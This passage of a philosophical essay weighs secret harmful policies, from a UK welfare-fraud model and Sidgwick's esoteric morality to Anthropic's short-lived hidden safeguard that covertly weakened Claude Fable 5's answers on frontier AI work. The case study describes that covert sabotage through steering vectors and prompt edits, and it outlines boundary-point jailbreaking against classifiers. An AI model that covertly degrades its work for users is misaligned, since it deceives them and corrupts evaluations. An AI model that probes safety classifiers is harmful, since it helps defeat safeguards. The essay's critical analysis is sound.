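| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department published only these comparisons, so claimants can't work out their own chances of a mistaken referral. Suppose, for illustration, that the model refers 10 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and 3 of those referrals are correct. The comparisons then imply that it refers 28 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, and that about 5 of those referrals are correct. That is 7 mistaken referrals per 1,000 requests in the younger group and about 23 in the older one.

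The department treats it as a good sign when a group has both more referrals and a higher share of correct ones, as people aged 16 to 24 do. That is a reasonable measure of how well the model finds fraud, but at the same invented rate, the model would still wrongly refer about 11 of every 1,000 requests from that age group, compared with 7 from people aged 35 to 44. An honest 20-year-old is at greater risk of a wrong referral because other requests that resemble hers are fraudulent.

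The typical harm seems modest. When the model flagged a request that an employee then approved, the median delay was one day, while requests that no fraud check had flagged were typically paid the same day. A day may still matter to someone who has asked for an advance because they can't pay their bills. The department concluded that continuing to use the model was reasonable, but said it would retrain the model because of the disparities by age and nationality.

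The benefit is harder to judge. The department says the model is about three times as effective as random checks and has helped cut estimated fraud in advances by more than half. But Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* puts the number of correctly flagged claims at about 2,300 a year, or less than 0.2% of applications. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) wrote to the Public Accounts Committee in July about its assessment of the model's effectiveness, and Parliament published the letter in September.

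In its *Universal Credit Advances Model* record of December 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions withheld the model's design, its training data and how often officials use it, relying on a section of the Freedom of Information Act that protects law enforcement. The IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, saw some of the classified information and reported in August that it was satisfied the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This doesn't explain why the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often. A model can produce such a gap without using nationality if it uses other facts that tend to go with nationality.

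### Would error rates help fraudsters?

Publishing rates by group could help fraudsters a little. Someone with a false identity, unlike an honest claimant, can choose their age and nationality. A fraudster could also see from the British figures that the model refers relatively few people who report an illness.

But these figures describe whole groups and don't show which facts the model uses or how much weight it gives them. A false claim of illness might not lower the fraudster's score, and the figures go out of date when the department retrains the model. The department evidently thought the risk was acceptable, because it published the figures and kept using the model while still withholding its design.

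The Dutch government could have published similar figures for SyRI, such as the share of risk reports in each district that turned out to be mistaken. These figures would have given residents grounds for a complaint and the court some of the evidence it lacked, without revealing to fraudsters which indicators earned points.

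## Whether secrecy can ever make a harm right

Someone could agree that people in the Dutch "problem districts" had good grounds to object to SyRI and still think officials were right to keep them uninformed. On this view, their objections are one drawback among many, and a secret policy is right if it does more good than any alternative. Henry Sidgwick gave the classic argument for this position. As a utilitarian, he judged acts by how much happiness they produce for everyone.

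### Lying and celibacy

Some exceptions to moral rules need no secrecy. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, gave the example of a voter who lies when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. A utilitarian may think this lie useful, and if people learn to distrust all such answers, the ballot becomes more secret. This reasoning works for every voter, so a utilitarian can recommend the exception to everyone.

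Other exceptions do good only while few people make them. Sidgwick compared them to crossing a bridge: an army might break it, but that doesn't show that a single traveller does any damage. Celibacy is an example. If everyone chose it, humanity would die out, yet we don't blame a person who stays single, because enough other people want to marry. We can even say publicly that celibacy is permissible, since saying so doesn't weaken anyone's wish to marry.

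A few lies may do more good than harm in a society where most people are truthful. But people are truthful partly because they believe lying is wrong, and Sidgwick expected this belief to fade if they all accepted that anyone may lie when it seems useful. A utilitarian who tells a useful lie may therefore have to hide her belief that such lies are right.

Sidgwick concluded that the right act can depend on who will find out about it. A utilitarian may do, and privately recommend, something she shouldn't advocate openly. She may teach one group what she shouldn't teach another. She may do in relative secrecy what would be wrong to do in public. If she can count on perfect secrecy, she may even do what she shouldn't recommend to a friend.

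He then applied this reasoning to the doctrine itself. Most people believe that secrecy can't make a bad act good. He thought this belief was useful because people readily hide their misdeeds without moral encouragement, and public disapproval can restrain only the acts that become known. He concluded that a utilitarian should leave the belief alone, and that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric". An esoteric morality is one that some people follow and conceal from others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luban called the further step of concealing the doctrine itself "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

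Sidgwick himself found these conclusions paradoxical and thought that cases calling for secrecy would be rare. He warned that concealment usually damages a person's own habit of truthfulness. He also wrote that when members of a profession quietly relax a moral rule that everyone else accepts, they have mostly done so for their own convenience, not for the good of the community. He expected a utilitarian either to defend the relaxed rule openly or, more often, to get the ordinary rule enforced. Sidgwick offers little support for the invented company that secretly gives small firms a weaker model, because its managers relaxed the rule against misleading customers to save the company money.

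### A donation, an interrogation, a deserter and a surgeon

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, whose 2010 defence of Sidgwick came up earlier, think that secrecy is part of any coherent consequentialism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013), in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, the Polish version of their paper, give an example for each of his four claims:

- **Recommending something privately but not openly.** A rich person ought to give the poor everything she can spare. If campaigners said so, many people might give up on ethics altogether, and the poor would get less than if the campaigners had asked for 10% of everyone's income. So they should ask for 10% in public and tell a friend who could bear it that she should give much more.
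- **Teaching different groups different things.** An officer teaches a few carefully chosen interrogators how to break a terrorist psychologically. He tells everyone else to treat prisoners humanely, because he can't trust them to use such methods only when necessary.
- **Doing in relative secrecy what would be wrong in public.** A soldier with two small children deserts, and the penalty is life in prison. Only one or two people know, and the general can trust them. He quietly gives the soldier duties behind the lines and has the records destroyed. If soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well.
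- **Doing in perfect secrecy what one shouldn't even recommend.** A surgeon is operating on a patient's brain. Four others will die without a heart, a liver or a kidney, and the patient is a perfect match for all of them. If he died on the table, nobody would suspect anything.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the surgeon in this story should kill his patient. They think the killing seems monstrous because we never meet a surgeon who can be certain of perfect secrecy and of his own self-control. They think it is probably better, in real hospitals, to say in public and in private that no doctor should ever consider killing a patient who wants to live.

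The deserter's case is the hardest for Sidgwick's critics, because two children keep their father and the army is no weaker. But the secret protects the soldier, much as judges in Dan-Cohen's soundproof room secretly spare people who acted under threat. The campaigners mislead donors about what they owe but take nothing from them by force, and the terrorist knows what the interrogators are doing to him. Only the surgeon gravely harms someone and hides it from that person. His case is therefore the closest of the four to that of a company whose justification depends on secrecy, and it is the one de Lazari-Radek and Singer are least willing to apply to real life.

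De Lazari-Radek and Singer have another argument that doesn't require anyone to be a utilitarian. The British philosopher Brad Hooker thinks we should follow the shared rules that would do the most good if nearly everyone accepted them, but he lets people break a rule to prevent a disaster. De Lazari-Radek and Singer imagine a country that can defend itself only if its soldiers stay at their posts until someone orders a retreat. Almost none of the soldiers can judge when a battle is lost, and if they were allowed to decide for themselves, they would run at the first sign of danger. One brilliant soldier correctly sees that his platoon's position is hopeless, and escapes. A television crew asks him why he left. If he explains on air that the rule has an exception for disasters, other soldiers will start using it, and the country may fall. He should probably make something up, so Hooker's own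 theory sometimes requires secrecy.

This argument is sound but limited. Anyone who would break a rule to prevent a disaster should also be willing to keep quiet about breaking it when talking would cause another disaster. A company could use the argument to defend a hidden safeguard that was the only way to stop a pathogen from killing thousands of people, but not one that just works slightly better than an open safeguard.

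### Eggleston's case against a publicity condition

Eggleston defends Sidgwick from another direction, by attacking the idea that a moral theory has to be public. The three versions of this requirement that he distinguishes can be compared by asking what utilitarianism might recommend about itself:

| What the theory recommends | Ban on self-effacing theories | Ban on esoteric theories | Rawls's publicity condition |
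|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody should believe the theory | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Only officials should believe it | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone may believe it, but nobody should admit to it | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Sidgwick's utilitarianism belongs in the second row, since he wanted an "enlightened few" to hold views that they kept from everyone else.

The philosopher Kurt Baier thought "esoteric morality" was a contradiction in terms. Following Samuel Scheffler, Eggleston answers that a definition can't settle the matter. If Baier is right about the word "morality", a consequentialist can stop using it and ask whether we should follow moral principles or consequentialist ones.

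Another complaint is that a theory shouldn't recommend beliefs that are false by its own standards. Eggleston replies that we can have practical reasons for holding a belief as well as evidence that it is true. He uses this distinction against an argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams argued that if utilitarianism is true, it is probably better that people don't believe it, and if it is false, it is certainly better that they don't, so it is better either way. But "better" means more useful in the first half of the argument and more accurate in the second.

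Eggleston argues that nearly every moral theory, even Kant's, fails the weakest version. Kant's theory would forbid a woman to lie even if her only alternative would make every rational being abandon Kant's ethics. A theory can pass only if it ranks its own survival above every other duty, including the duty not to kill innocent people, and hardly anyone would accept such a theory.

He makes a strong case, but it concerns whole moral theories. People can accept a rule against secretly selling customers a weaker product without continuing to accept the theories of Kant, Rawls or Sidgwick.

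### Government House

Williams objected mainly to the kind of society that Sidgwick's doctrine seemed to suit. He called the doctrine "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Singer describes what Williams had in mind in an interview reprinted in Bet On It's *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*. Officials in a white Victorian building make simple rules for the "natives" and teach them that it is always right to obey. The officials know that it isn't, and they secretly break the rules when they think it useful.

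Singer agrees that the colonial attitude is objectionable but denies that esoteric morality depends on it. A person can have a good reason to break a rule secretly without feeling superior to anyone. The general who spares the deserter, for instance, need not think himself wiser than his soldiers.

Some recent work supports Singer's side. *Government House Moral Theory* (2021), a chapter of Brian Kogelmann's book *Secret Government*, examines whether officials may hide the reasons and moral theories behind their policies. A utilitarian official might, for example, defend her recommendations in the language of another theory. Kogelmann tries to construct arguments from Williams's writings for a blanket ban on such false rationales. He concludes that none of them succeeds and that the ban lacks a compelling justification.

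An official can hide her reasons without hiding what she does to people. Suppose she wants a flood barrier because it will produce the most happiness, but tells voters it protects their property rights. The farmer whose field she needs still knows where the barrier will go and how much land he will lose, and he can fight it in court. The small firms can't fight the switch to a weaker model, because they don't know about it. So one can accept Kogelmann's conclusion and still condemn the firms' supplier.

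A false reason does more damage when people need the true one to judge the burden placed on them. If a company says it gives nurses weaker answers to prevent poisonings, but really does so to save on computing, the nurses will look for ways to prevent poisonings with fewer mistakes instead of offering to pay more for better answers, which might have solved the problem.

Williams's picture also raises the problem of who controls the officials. The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being under anyone's arbitrary power. He calls power arbitrary unless something forces those who hold it to serve the interests of the people under it, and those interests must be ones people could openly avow. Even a kind master therefore makes his slaves unfree. Eggleston points out that a hidden morality might be compatible with freedom on this definition if it served people's common interests,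 but Pettit requires that something force the powerful to serve them. Customers can't force a company to do anything about a policy that nobody outside the company knows about, however well the company means.

### Who gets the blame

In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, Hooker (2016) starts his case for public rules from a concession by his opponents, de Lazari-Radek and Singer. He reports that they agree that society needs rules against stealing, lying and breaking promises, and that people should normally decide what to do by following them. They also accept that if someone rightly breaks such a rule in secret and is found out through bad luck, the public should sometimes react with hostility, because otherwise people would conclude that the rule no longer holds.

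So if the surgeon's colleagues found out what he had done, they might be right to condemn him for doing the right thing. Sidgwick too had thought it could be best for one person to do an act and for everyone else to blame him for it.

Hooker objects that this separates wrongness from deserved blame. We normally blame people because they have done wrong, not because blaming them will have good effects. If wrongness and deserved blame go together, and the public rules determine whom we should blame, then the same rules determine which acts are wrong. On this view, the surgeon acted wrongly whether or not anyone finds out.

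A consistent utilitarian can refuse the first step, because she judges blame, like any other act, by its results. Hooker replies that she then has to accept some strange consequences. For example, a man who lies paralysed on his deathbed, unable to speak, finally understands that he has done much less good than he could have. Guilt would only make his last days worse, so the utilitarian must say that he shouldn't blame himself. Whether this refutes her depends on how firmly one believes that guilt should follow wrongdoing even when it does no good.

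Hooker admits that shared rules are less compelling in a world with one genius and a million people who can follow only very simple rules, but says he is looking for a morality for people of broadly similar intelligence. The staff and users of AI companies fit that description. A company's staff may know more about attackers than a nurse does, but they have no special ability to understand moral rules.

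Even those who side with Sidgwick have to accept that a company which secretly harms its users for the greater good can't call those users unfair for condemning it when they find out. By the utilitarian's own reasoning, the users' anger may be what keeps other companies honest.

### What people do because they expect a rule

Hooker asks how much confidence you would have in other people if you knew they felt free to steal from you or lie to you whenever they could convince themselves it did more good than harm. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi made this point central to his ethics. He argued that the value of a moral rule includes what he called its expectation effects, the things people do because they expect others to follow it. For example, a farmer plants a crop because he expects to own the harvest, and a patient agrees to an operation because he expects the surgeon to try to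 save him.

These effects can easily outweigh what an exception achieves. A surgeon who kills one patient to save four saves a net three lives. Suppose a region's hospitals treat 100,000 patients a year, and people learn that surgeons there consider such killings permissible. If one patient in 10,000 stays away out of fear and dies as a result, ten people die each year. The rule against killing patients prevents those deaths, although nobody can point to a particular operation that prevented them.

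Sidgwick would reply that one secret killing doesn't change what patients expect. That is true if only one surgeon ever thinks of it. But patients' expectations depend on more than the cases they have heard about, because they also have some knowledge of what surgeons believe, how hospitals train them and what they stand to gain. If most surgeons found Sidgwick's argument convincing, patients could work out that they were at risk even if no killing ever came to light.

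The philosopher Adrian Piper has argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people in a society made up entirely of utilitarians would find it hard to plan together, because they could not rely on promises that anyone might break after recalculating the consequences. Singer is more optimistic. He told the interviewer Joe Walker that he would trust a fellow utilitarian to miss an appointment only for something more important, such as driving a sick person to hospital, and to phone first. Walker suggested that trust might fall as utilitarians became more common and rise again once nearly everyone was one, and Singer agreed. On that account, utilitarians' secret exceptions can do a lot of damage in our own society, where some people are utilitarians and many are not.

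### Secrecy as a gamble

De Lazari-Radek and Singer could stipulate that nobody would ever find out about the surgeon, but a company has to account for the chance that its secret will come out. Suppose a harmful policy is worth 10 while it stays hidden and −40 once people know about it, while an open alternative is worth 6. These figures count the benefits and harms to everyone, so the 10 already includes the harm to the people kept uninformed.

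If the chance of exposure is *q*, the hidden policy is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* on average, which equals 10 − 50*q*. This is more than 6 only if *q* is below 8%. More generally, if the hidden policy is worth *H*, exposure costs *L* and the open alternative is worth *O*, hiding wins only when

*q* < (*H* − *O*) / (*H* + *L*)

An 8% limit may sound easy to stay under, but the risk builds up over time. If the chance of exposure is 3% a year, it passes the limit in the third year:

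| Years in use | Chance of exposure by then | Average value of hiding | Value of the open alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 8.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 7.0 | 6 |
| 3 | 8.7% | 5.6 | 6 |
| 5 | 14.1% | 2.9 | 6 |
| 10 | 26.3% | −3.1 | 6 |

In the table, 10 and −40 are totals, however long the policy lasts. If a company ends the policy after two years, the risk of exposure continues, because the records and the people who worked on it are still there. If 20 employees know the secret and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one reveals it in the first year is about 9.5%, which is already over the limit.

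The open alternative affects the answer as much as the risk does. Managers who forget to look for an open policy will compare the hidden one with doing nothing, which is worth 0, and accept a risk of up to 20%. If they find an open policy worth 9, they should accept a risk of no more than 2%. A company defending a secret harm should therefore be able to list the open policies it considered and explain why each was worse.

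It is also likely to overestimate the hidden policy's value of 10, since people can't report a harm they don't know about. If the true value is 7, the limit falls from 8% to about 2%.

There is little good evidence on how often such secrets come out. Walker told Singer that the only noble lies he could think of had gone badly for the liar, such as the US Surgeon General's early pandemic advice that masks didn't work, which may have been meant to save supplies for medical staff. He added that successful lies might by definition stay hidden. Singer couldn't immediately name one that had worked. We can't estimate the rate of exposure from exposed secrets alone, but a company that has kept its secrets so far can't assume the rate is low.

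### What suspicion costs

The calculation so far assumes that a secret harms trust only once somebody discovers it. But users who merely suspect a policy already trust the unaltered answers less.

Suppose a company gives a million answers and secretly weakens 1,000 of them. Each of the others is worth one unit to its recipient. If users come to suspect that the company is doing this, they may check important answers elsewhere or ignore good advice. If this reduces the value of each unaltered answer by only 2%, users lose 0.02 × 999,000, or about 20,000 units. To make up for that, weakening each answer would have to do about 20 times as much good as an ordinary answer does. This might be true if all 1,000 went to people trying to make weapons. It is much less likely if nine in ten went to innocent users.

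Secret exceptions also harm companies that have made none. Users can't easily tell an honest company from one that hides its exceptions well, so when one company is caught, people can come to distrust the rest. A denial won't help much if the company is known to believe that secret exceptions are sometimes right, because it would issue the same denial if it were making one.

Sidgwick wanted to keep the doctrine itself quiet to avoid this problem. It is too late for that, because he published his argument and philosophers have discussed it ever since. Singer doesn't try to hide his own views from anyone who asks. He said in the interview that if a donor questions why he should give only 10%, campaigners should admit that they chose the figure because people would generally accept it, and that the donor should give more if he can. A donor who asks will therefore be told the truth, which makes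 this exception much milder than one its author would keep denying.

### Choosing a policy that others may predict

The damage from suspicion depends on what people believe about a company's policy, not on any particular action the company takes. Some decision theories account for this with a rule to choose the whole policy that would be best to have, given that others may predict it.

Causal decision theory, the more traditional approach, evaluates an act by what it will cause. Suppose a small firm has already signed a contract with an AI company. The AI company's managers know that the firm trusts them and that nothing they do secretly will change its decision to sign. Hiding the harmful policy is worth 10 and the open alternative is worth 6, so under this theory they should hide the policy if they are certain it will stay secret.

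Under policy-level theories, this is the wrong way to choose. One of them is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with the AI researcher Nate Soares. In functional decision theory, people should choose as if they were settling what their whole way of deciding produces, including in any prediction someone else has already made of it. The firm signed because it expected the managers to reason in a certain way. If managers who reason like these would always hide the harmful policy, a firm that understood them would never have signed.

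A calculation shows how accurate the firm's prediction has to be. Suppose the firm correctly predicts the company's policy with probability *r*. It signs if it expects openness, and otherwise it goes elsewhere and nobody gains anything. There is still no risk of exposure after signing.

- With the open policy, the firm signs only if it predicts correctly, so the policy is worth 6*r* on average.
- With the secret policy, the firm signs only if it predicts wrongly, so the policy is worth 10(1 − *r*).

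The open policy is better if 6*r* is greater than 10(1 − *r*), which is true when *r* is above 62.5%, so the firm needs to be only somewhat more accurate than a coin toss. If it is right 80% of the time, openness is worth 4.8 and secrecy 2. The firm can base its prediction on the company's contracts, past conduct and incentives, without discovering any altered answers. Adding the condition "only when nobody will find out" doesn't help the company, because the firm can predict that condition too.

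Sidgwick saw part of this. He wrote that in a society of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify a lie by saying that others in the same position wouldn't tell one, because he would have no reason to expect them to act differently. His traveller can cross the bridge safely only if the rest of the army isn't reasoning as he does. Similarly, if ten AI companies face the same choice and reason the same way, each should expect the others to hide the policy too. If each has a 3% yearly risk of exposure, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will be exposed in the first year, and all ten may then lose their users' trust.

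Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the firm has already made its prediction, so the managers would be giving up 4 units of value for nothing. They can accept that being the kind of managers who never hide such policies would have been useful, and still deny that this is a reason to act like them now. But both sides can agree that before the firm has decided whether to sign, even managers who follow causal decision theory have a reason to bind themselves, for example with a contract that imposes a large penalty for secret changes.

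Policy-level reasoning doesn't rule out every secret. A company can tell everyone that it keeps its filter's threshold confidential, and users who accept the published rule and error rate have no reason to leave over it. Operational secrecy can work even when users expect it, because it doesn't depend on their being wrong about how the company treats them.

The reasoning is also weaker when the stakes are very high. If the hidden policy were worth 100 and the open one still 6, openness would be the better choice only if the firm's predictions were right more than 94% of the time. A company that could prevent a catastrophe only through secrecy might reasonably accept losing many users.

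It gives no protection to people who can't predict a policy or do anything about it. Suppose an unconscious patient receives the wrong dose because her doctor relied on an answer the company had secretly weakened. She never chose the assistant, and she couldn't have gone elsewhere whatever the company's policy was. The same is true of young children and people who aren't born yet. Where all the victims are like this, *r* drops out of the calculation, and the hidden policy is again worth 10 against 6. Anyone who thinks the company still wrongs the patient has to argue on moral grounds, either that the calculation gave her injury too little weight or that the company owed her a justification she could have accepted if she had been awake to hear it.

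## Safeguards that users cannot see: the Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and set it up to secretly weaken its answers to some users, much as the invented companies in the earlier examples did. Unlike the one that moved small firms to a weaker model, Anthropic published a description of what it was doing. It gave up the secrecy within two days, after a public outcry.

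### Page 13 of the system card

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card. According to Understanding AI, the outcry was about a statement on page 13 concerning requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were software that feeds text to a model in its first long stage of training, systems that spread training over many chips, and chip design.

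Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original wording the next day. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective by methods such as these:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text of a request, for example by adding instructions, before the model processes it.
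- **Steering vectors** are lists of numbers that the system adds to the model's activations while it writes, which pushes the answer in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** retrains a small part of the model, or a small add-on to it, and leaves the rest as it was.

Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures suggest a heavy burden on a few customers. If those organisations were of average size, they would send less than 0.1% of all traffic, and Anthropic would be weakening its answers to more than 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, the share would still be more than 3%.

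Fable 5's other new safeguards were all visible to users. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). In its launch post, Anthropic listed these areas, explained that flagged requests would go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and promised to tell users each time this happened, but it didn't mention the hidden safeguard.

Anthropic also wrote in the post that in sessions with no switch to Opus, Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that the company gave to selected partners. But sessions in which Anthropic secretly weakened the answers also involved no switch, so anyone who relied on the post would have assumed that Fable 5 was performing as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions too.

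### The reversal

AI researchers, developers and policy experts began protesting on social media within hours, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Some of them usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Goldman adds that developers had complained earlier in the year, when Anthropic quietly changed its coding tool and they found it worked less well.

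Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement to *Wired*: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the ..." Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in a list of corrections at the front.

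Several news reports misdescribed the first version of the hidden safeguard. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, and Engadget, in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, both reported that Fable 5 silently switched to a less capable model. WinBuzzer (2026) called the safeguard an anti-distillation measure. But Anthropic had written that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model, and its distillation safeguard was separate and visible to users. An affected user therefore received work from Fable 5 that Anthropic had deliberately made worse, rather than the best work of an older model.

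US export controls took Fable 5 offline from 12 June to 1 July, but this was a separate matter, described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### Why Anthropic limited the help

Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Such terms mainly restrain people who care about following them, and Anthropic wrote that a technical safeguard would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic later clarified that it was mainly worried about foreign adversaries, who can easily open new accounts when it closes their old ones.

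Anthropic also gave a safety reason. Recent models could speed up the development of their successors, and it feared that less careful developers would use Fable 5 to build systems that were as dangerous but less well safeguarded. It said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. After the reversal, a spokesperson added a national security reason, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that the US and its allies were ahead in advanced chips and that Claude should not help adversaries catch up.

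These are reasons to refuse help, and a company can refuse openly. Hiding the refusal needs a further reason.

### Why it hid the limit

When Anthropic apologised, it said it had made the safeguard invisible so that it could release the model quickly with "very few false positives". People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible one more narrowly.

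The worry about probing was realistic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay that criticises the policy but tries to state the best case for it, cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a technique published by the UK's AI Security Institute. An attacker using it sends a classifier many versions of a prompt, records which ones are flagged, and builds the next versions from the results. The technique has produced universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers. Each notice that a safeguard has acted gives the attacker another result to work from.

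An example with invented numbers shows why less probing can mean fewer false positives. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1. Attackers who get no feedback disguise their requests a little but still score at least 0.90. Attackers who see every flag keep rewording until they score 0.70. Below that score, they would no longer be asking for anything useful. To catch them, the company has to lower its threshold from 0.90 to 0.70. If 200 of every million innocent requests score above 0.90 and 2,500 score above 0.70, the visible safeguard produces more than twelve times as many false positives without catching any more attackers.

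Hiding the safeguard would slow attackers but not stop them. Suppose Fable 5 solves 80% of a set of engineering tasks at full strength and 50% when weakened. By the usual statistical standards, an attacker would need to try about 40 tasks in each of two wordings to be fairly sure that one wording triggers the safeguard and the other doesn't. With a visible notice, he would know after a single request. The extra testing helps the defender, especially if each task takes hours, but a well-funded laboratory could afford it. One commenter on the essay made roughly this objection, predicting that Chinese developers would learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen Fable 5's full ability in AI research may not know what to compare the answers with.

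An ordinary engineer is much less likely to run 80 tests before trusting an answer, so the secrecy worked best on the people with the least time and money to uncover it.

The essay also raises the question of why, if hidden weakening resists attack better, Anthropic did not use it against cyberattacks and biological weapons, which seem more dangerous. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, asked why Anthropic did not use a visible classifier for AI research, as it did in the other areas. Part of the answer may be that Anthropic thought programmers would not accept anything as crude as the biology safeguard, which was visible but very broad. But because Anthropic was prepared to use a visible safeguard against pathogens, it is harder to argue that hiding the one for AI research was necessary for safety.

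### The price of worry

Anthropic reasoned that the hidden version was better for innocent users because it affected fewer of them. thezvi thinks this was the company's honest motive, and also its mistake. A hidden safeguard that acts on 0.03% of requests can make people nervous about many more, because any odd answer about machine learning could be sabotage. He suggested that worry about 3% of requests would be far worse than visibly switching 0.3% to Opus.

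His figures were only illustrations, but they allow a rough comparison. Suppose there are a million requests, and one visible switch does 1 unit of harm. Suppose a secretly weakened answer also does 1 unit, which is generous to Anthropic because the user doesn't know to look elsewhere. Let *w* be the harm of having to wonder whether an answer was weakened.

- The visible safeguard switches 3,000 requests, for a total harm of 3,000.
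- The hidden one weakens 300 requests and makes people wonder about 30,000, for a total harm of 300 + 30,000*w*.

The hidden version does less harm only if *w* is below 0.09. For a user who loses ten minutes to a switch to Opus, that means losing less than 54 seconds to wondering about an answer. Checking a long piece of code for deliberate weaknesses takes far longer.

If nobody had known about the safeguard, *w* would have been zero and the hidden version would have been much better. The argument that secrecy was kinder to innocent users therefore depended on their not knowing about the safeguard. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the policy, which weakened that argument.

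### The critics' case and the replies

Over the years, users' complaints about visible blocks have helped Anthropic make its classifiers more accurate. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that the hidden safeguard would have ended this feedback, and that Anthropic could also have widened the safeguard while outsiders noticed at most a general decline in quality.

One small piece of evidence supports this. After the reversal, a commenter on the essay reported that Fable 5 had handed over to Opus 4.8 while checking possible mathematical errors in a machine-learning paper. The work was so good that the commenter wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

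Anthropic's own search for mistakes would not show how they affected users. It keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives, but staff who read a flagged request can see at most that it looks innocent, not that its author spent the next week following bad advice.

Users had no way to appeal while the safeguard was hidden. Anthropic told them how to report a mistake only when it made the safeguard visible. They could then use a feedback command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down on the notice, or a form for developers.

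The damage to safety research worried even people who share Anthropic's concerns about AI. Much of this research involves training models or examining their internals, which is close to the work the safeguard targeted. The essay describes friends in the field who were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all because they couldn't tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard. Understanding AI reports a similar worry about academics who measure what models can do. A team might measure how much Fable 5 speeds up AI research, which is one way to judge how dangerous it is. If Anthropic secretly weakened the answers, the team would report that the model was less capable, and so safer, than it was.

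Anthropic had said that the vast majority of coding work would be unaffected. That was probably true, but a researcher could not find out whether her own work was an exception. With a visible switch to Opus, she still loses Fable 5's help, but she knows which results to discard.

Other critics suspected a commercial motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the view that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else's. He argued that the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic would gain power over its rivals. The essay makes the same complaint about a small group deciding what everyone else may use the best models for.

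The wording of Anthropic's documents gives this suspicion some support. *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, says the label for these refusals covers requests that could help develop "competing AI models", and it cites the company's commercial terms. A rule aimed only at careless developers would be written to spare careful ones. But a classifier can hardly detect how careful someone is from a question about chips.

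thezvi thinks Anthropic probably had both motives and was entitled to either. That is a good defence of the restriction but not of the secrecy. If protecting market share was part of the reason for hiding the weakened answers, customers were being misled partly for Anthropic's profit.

thezvi also accuses the critics of exaggeration. Every AI company trains its models to avoid certain subjects, and users can't see most of the effects, so in his view the dispute is about degree. There is something to this, but training of that kind gives everyone the same model. Users can compare their experiences, and reviewers can test the model they will get. Under Anthropic's policy, two people could pay for Fable 5 and get different levels of effort because a classifier suspected one of them, and a reviewer's tests might not have triggered the safeguard at all.

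Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping this category of refusals entirely would have been better. Lambert, in a note added to Interconnects, credited Anthropic with moving quickly but didn't think the change fully restored trust. The objections about power and competition also apply to the visible version.

### The model's reactions

Anthropic treats it as an open question whether its models have experiences that matter, and its system cards include a section on model welfare. In section 7.6 of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic describes two concerns about the hidden safeguard.

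Early prototypes of the safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and the model then showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress. Anthropic compares this behaviour to "answer thrashing", a pattern it had seen in an earlier model that would work out one answer but keep writing another. Anthropic then tracked signs of distress in the model's text and used probes to track them in its activations. It reports that the released version showed no more of these signs than the model without the safeguard.

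The second concern was that the safeguard might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them. Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, raised several concerns, and Anthropic considered the central ones resolved by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement but still had some concerns about it. Anthropic doesn't list any of these concerns in the section, so readers can't judge whether honesty towards users was among them.

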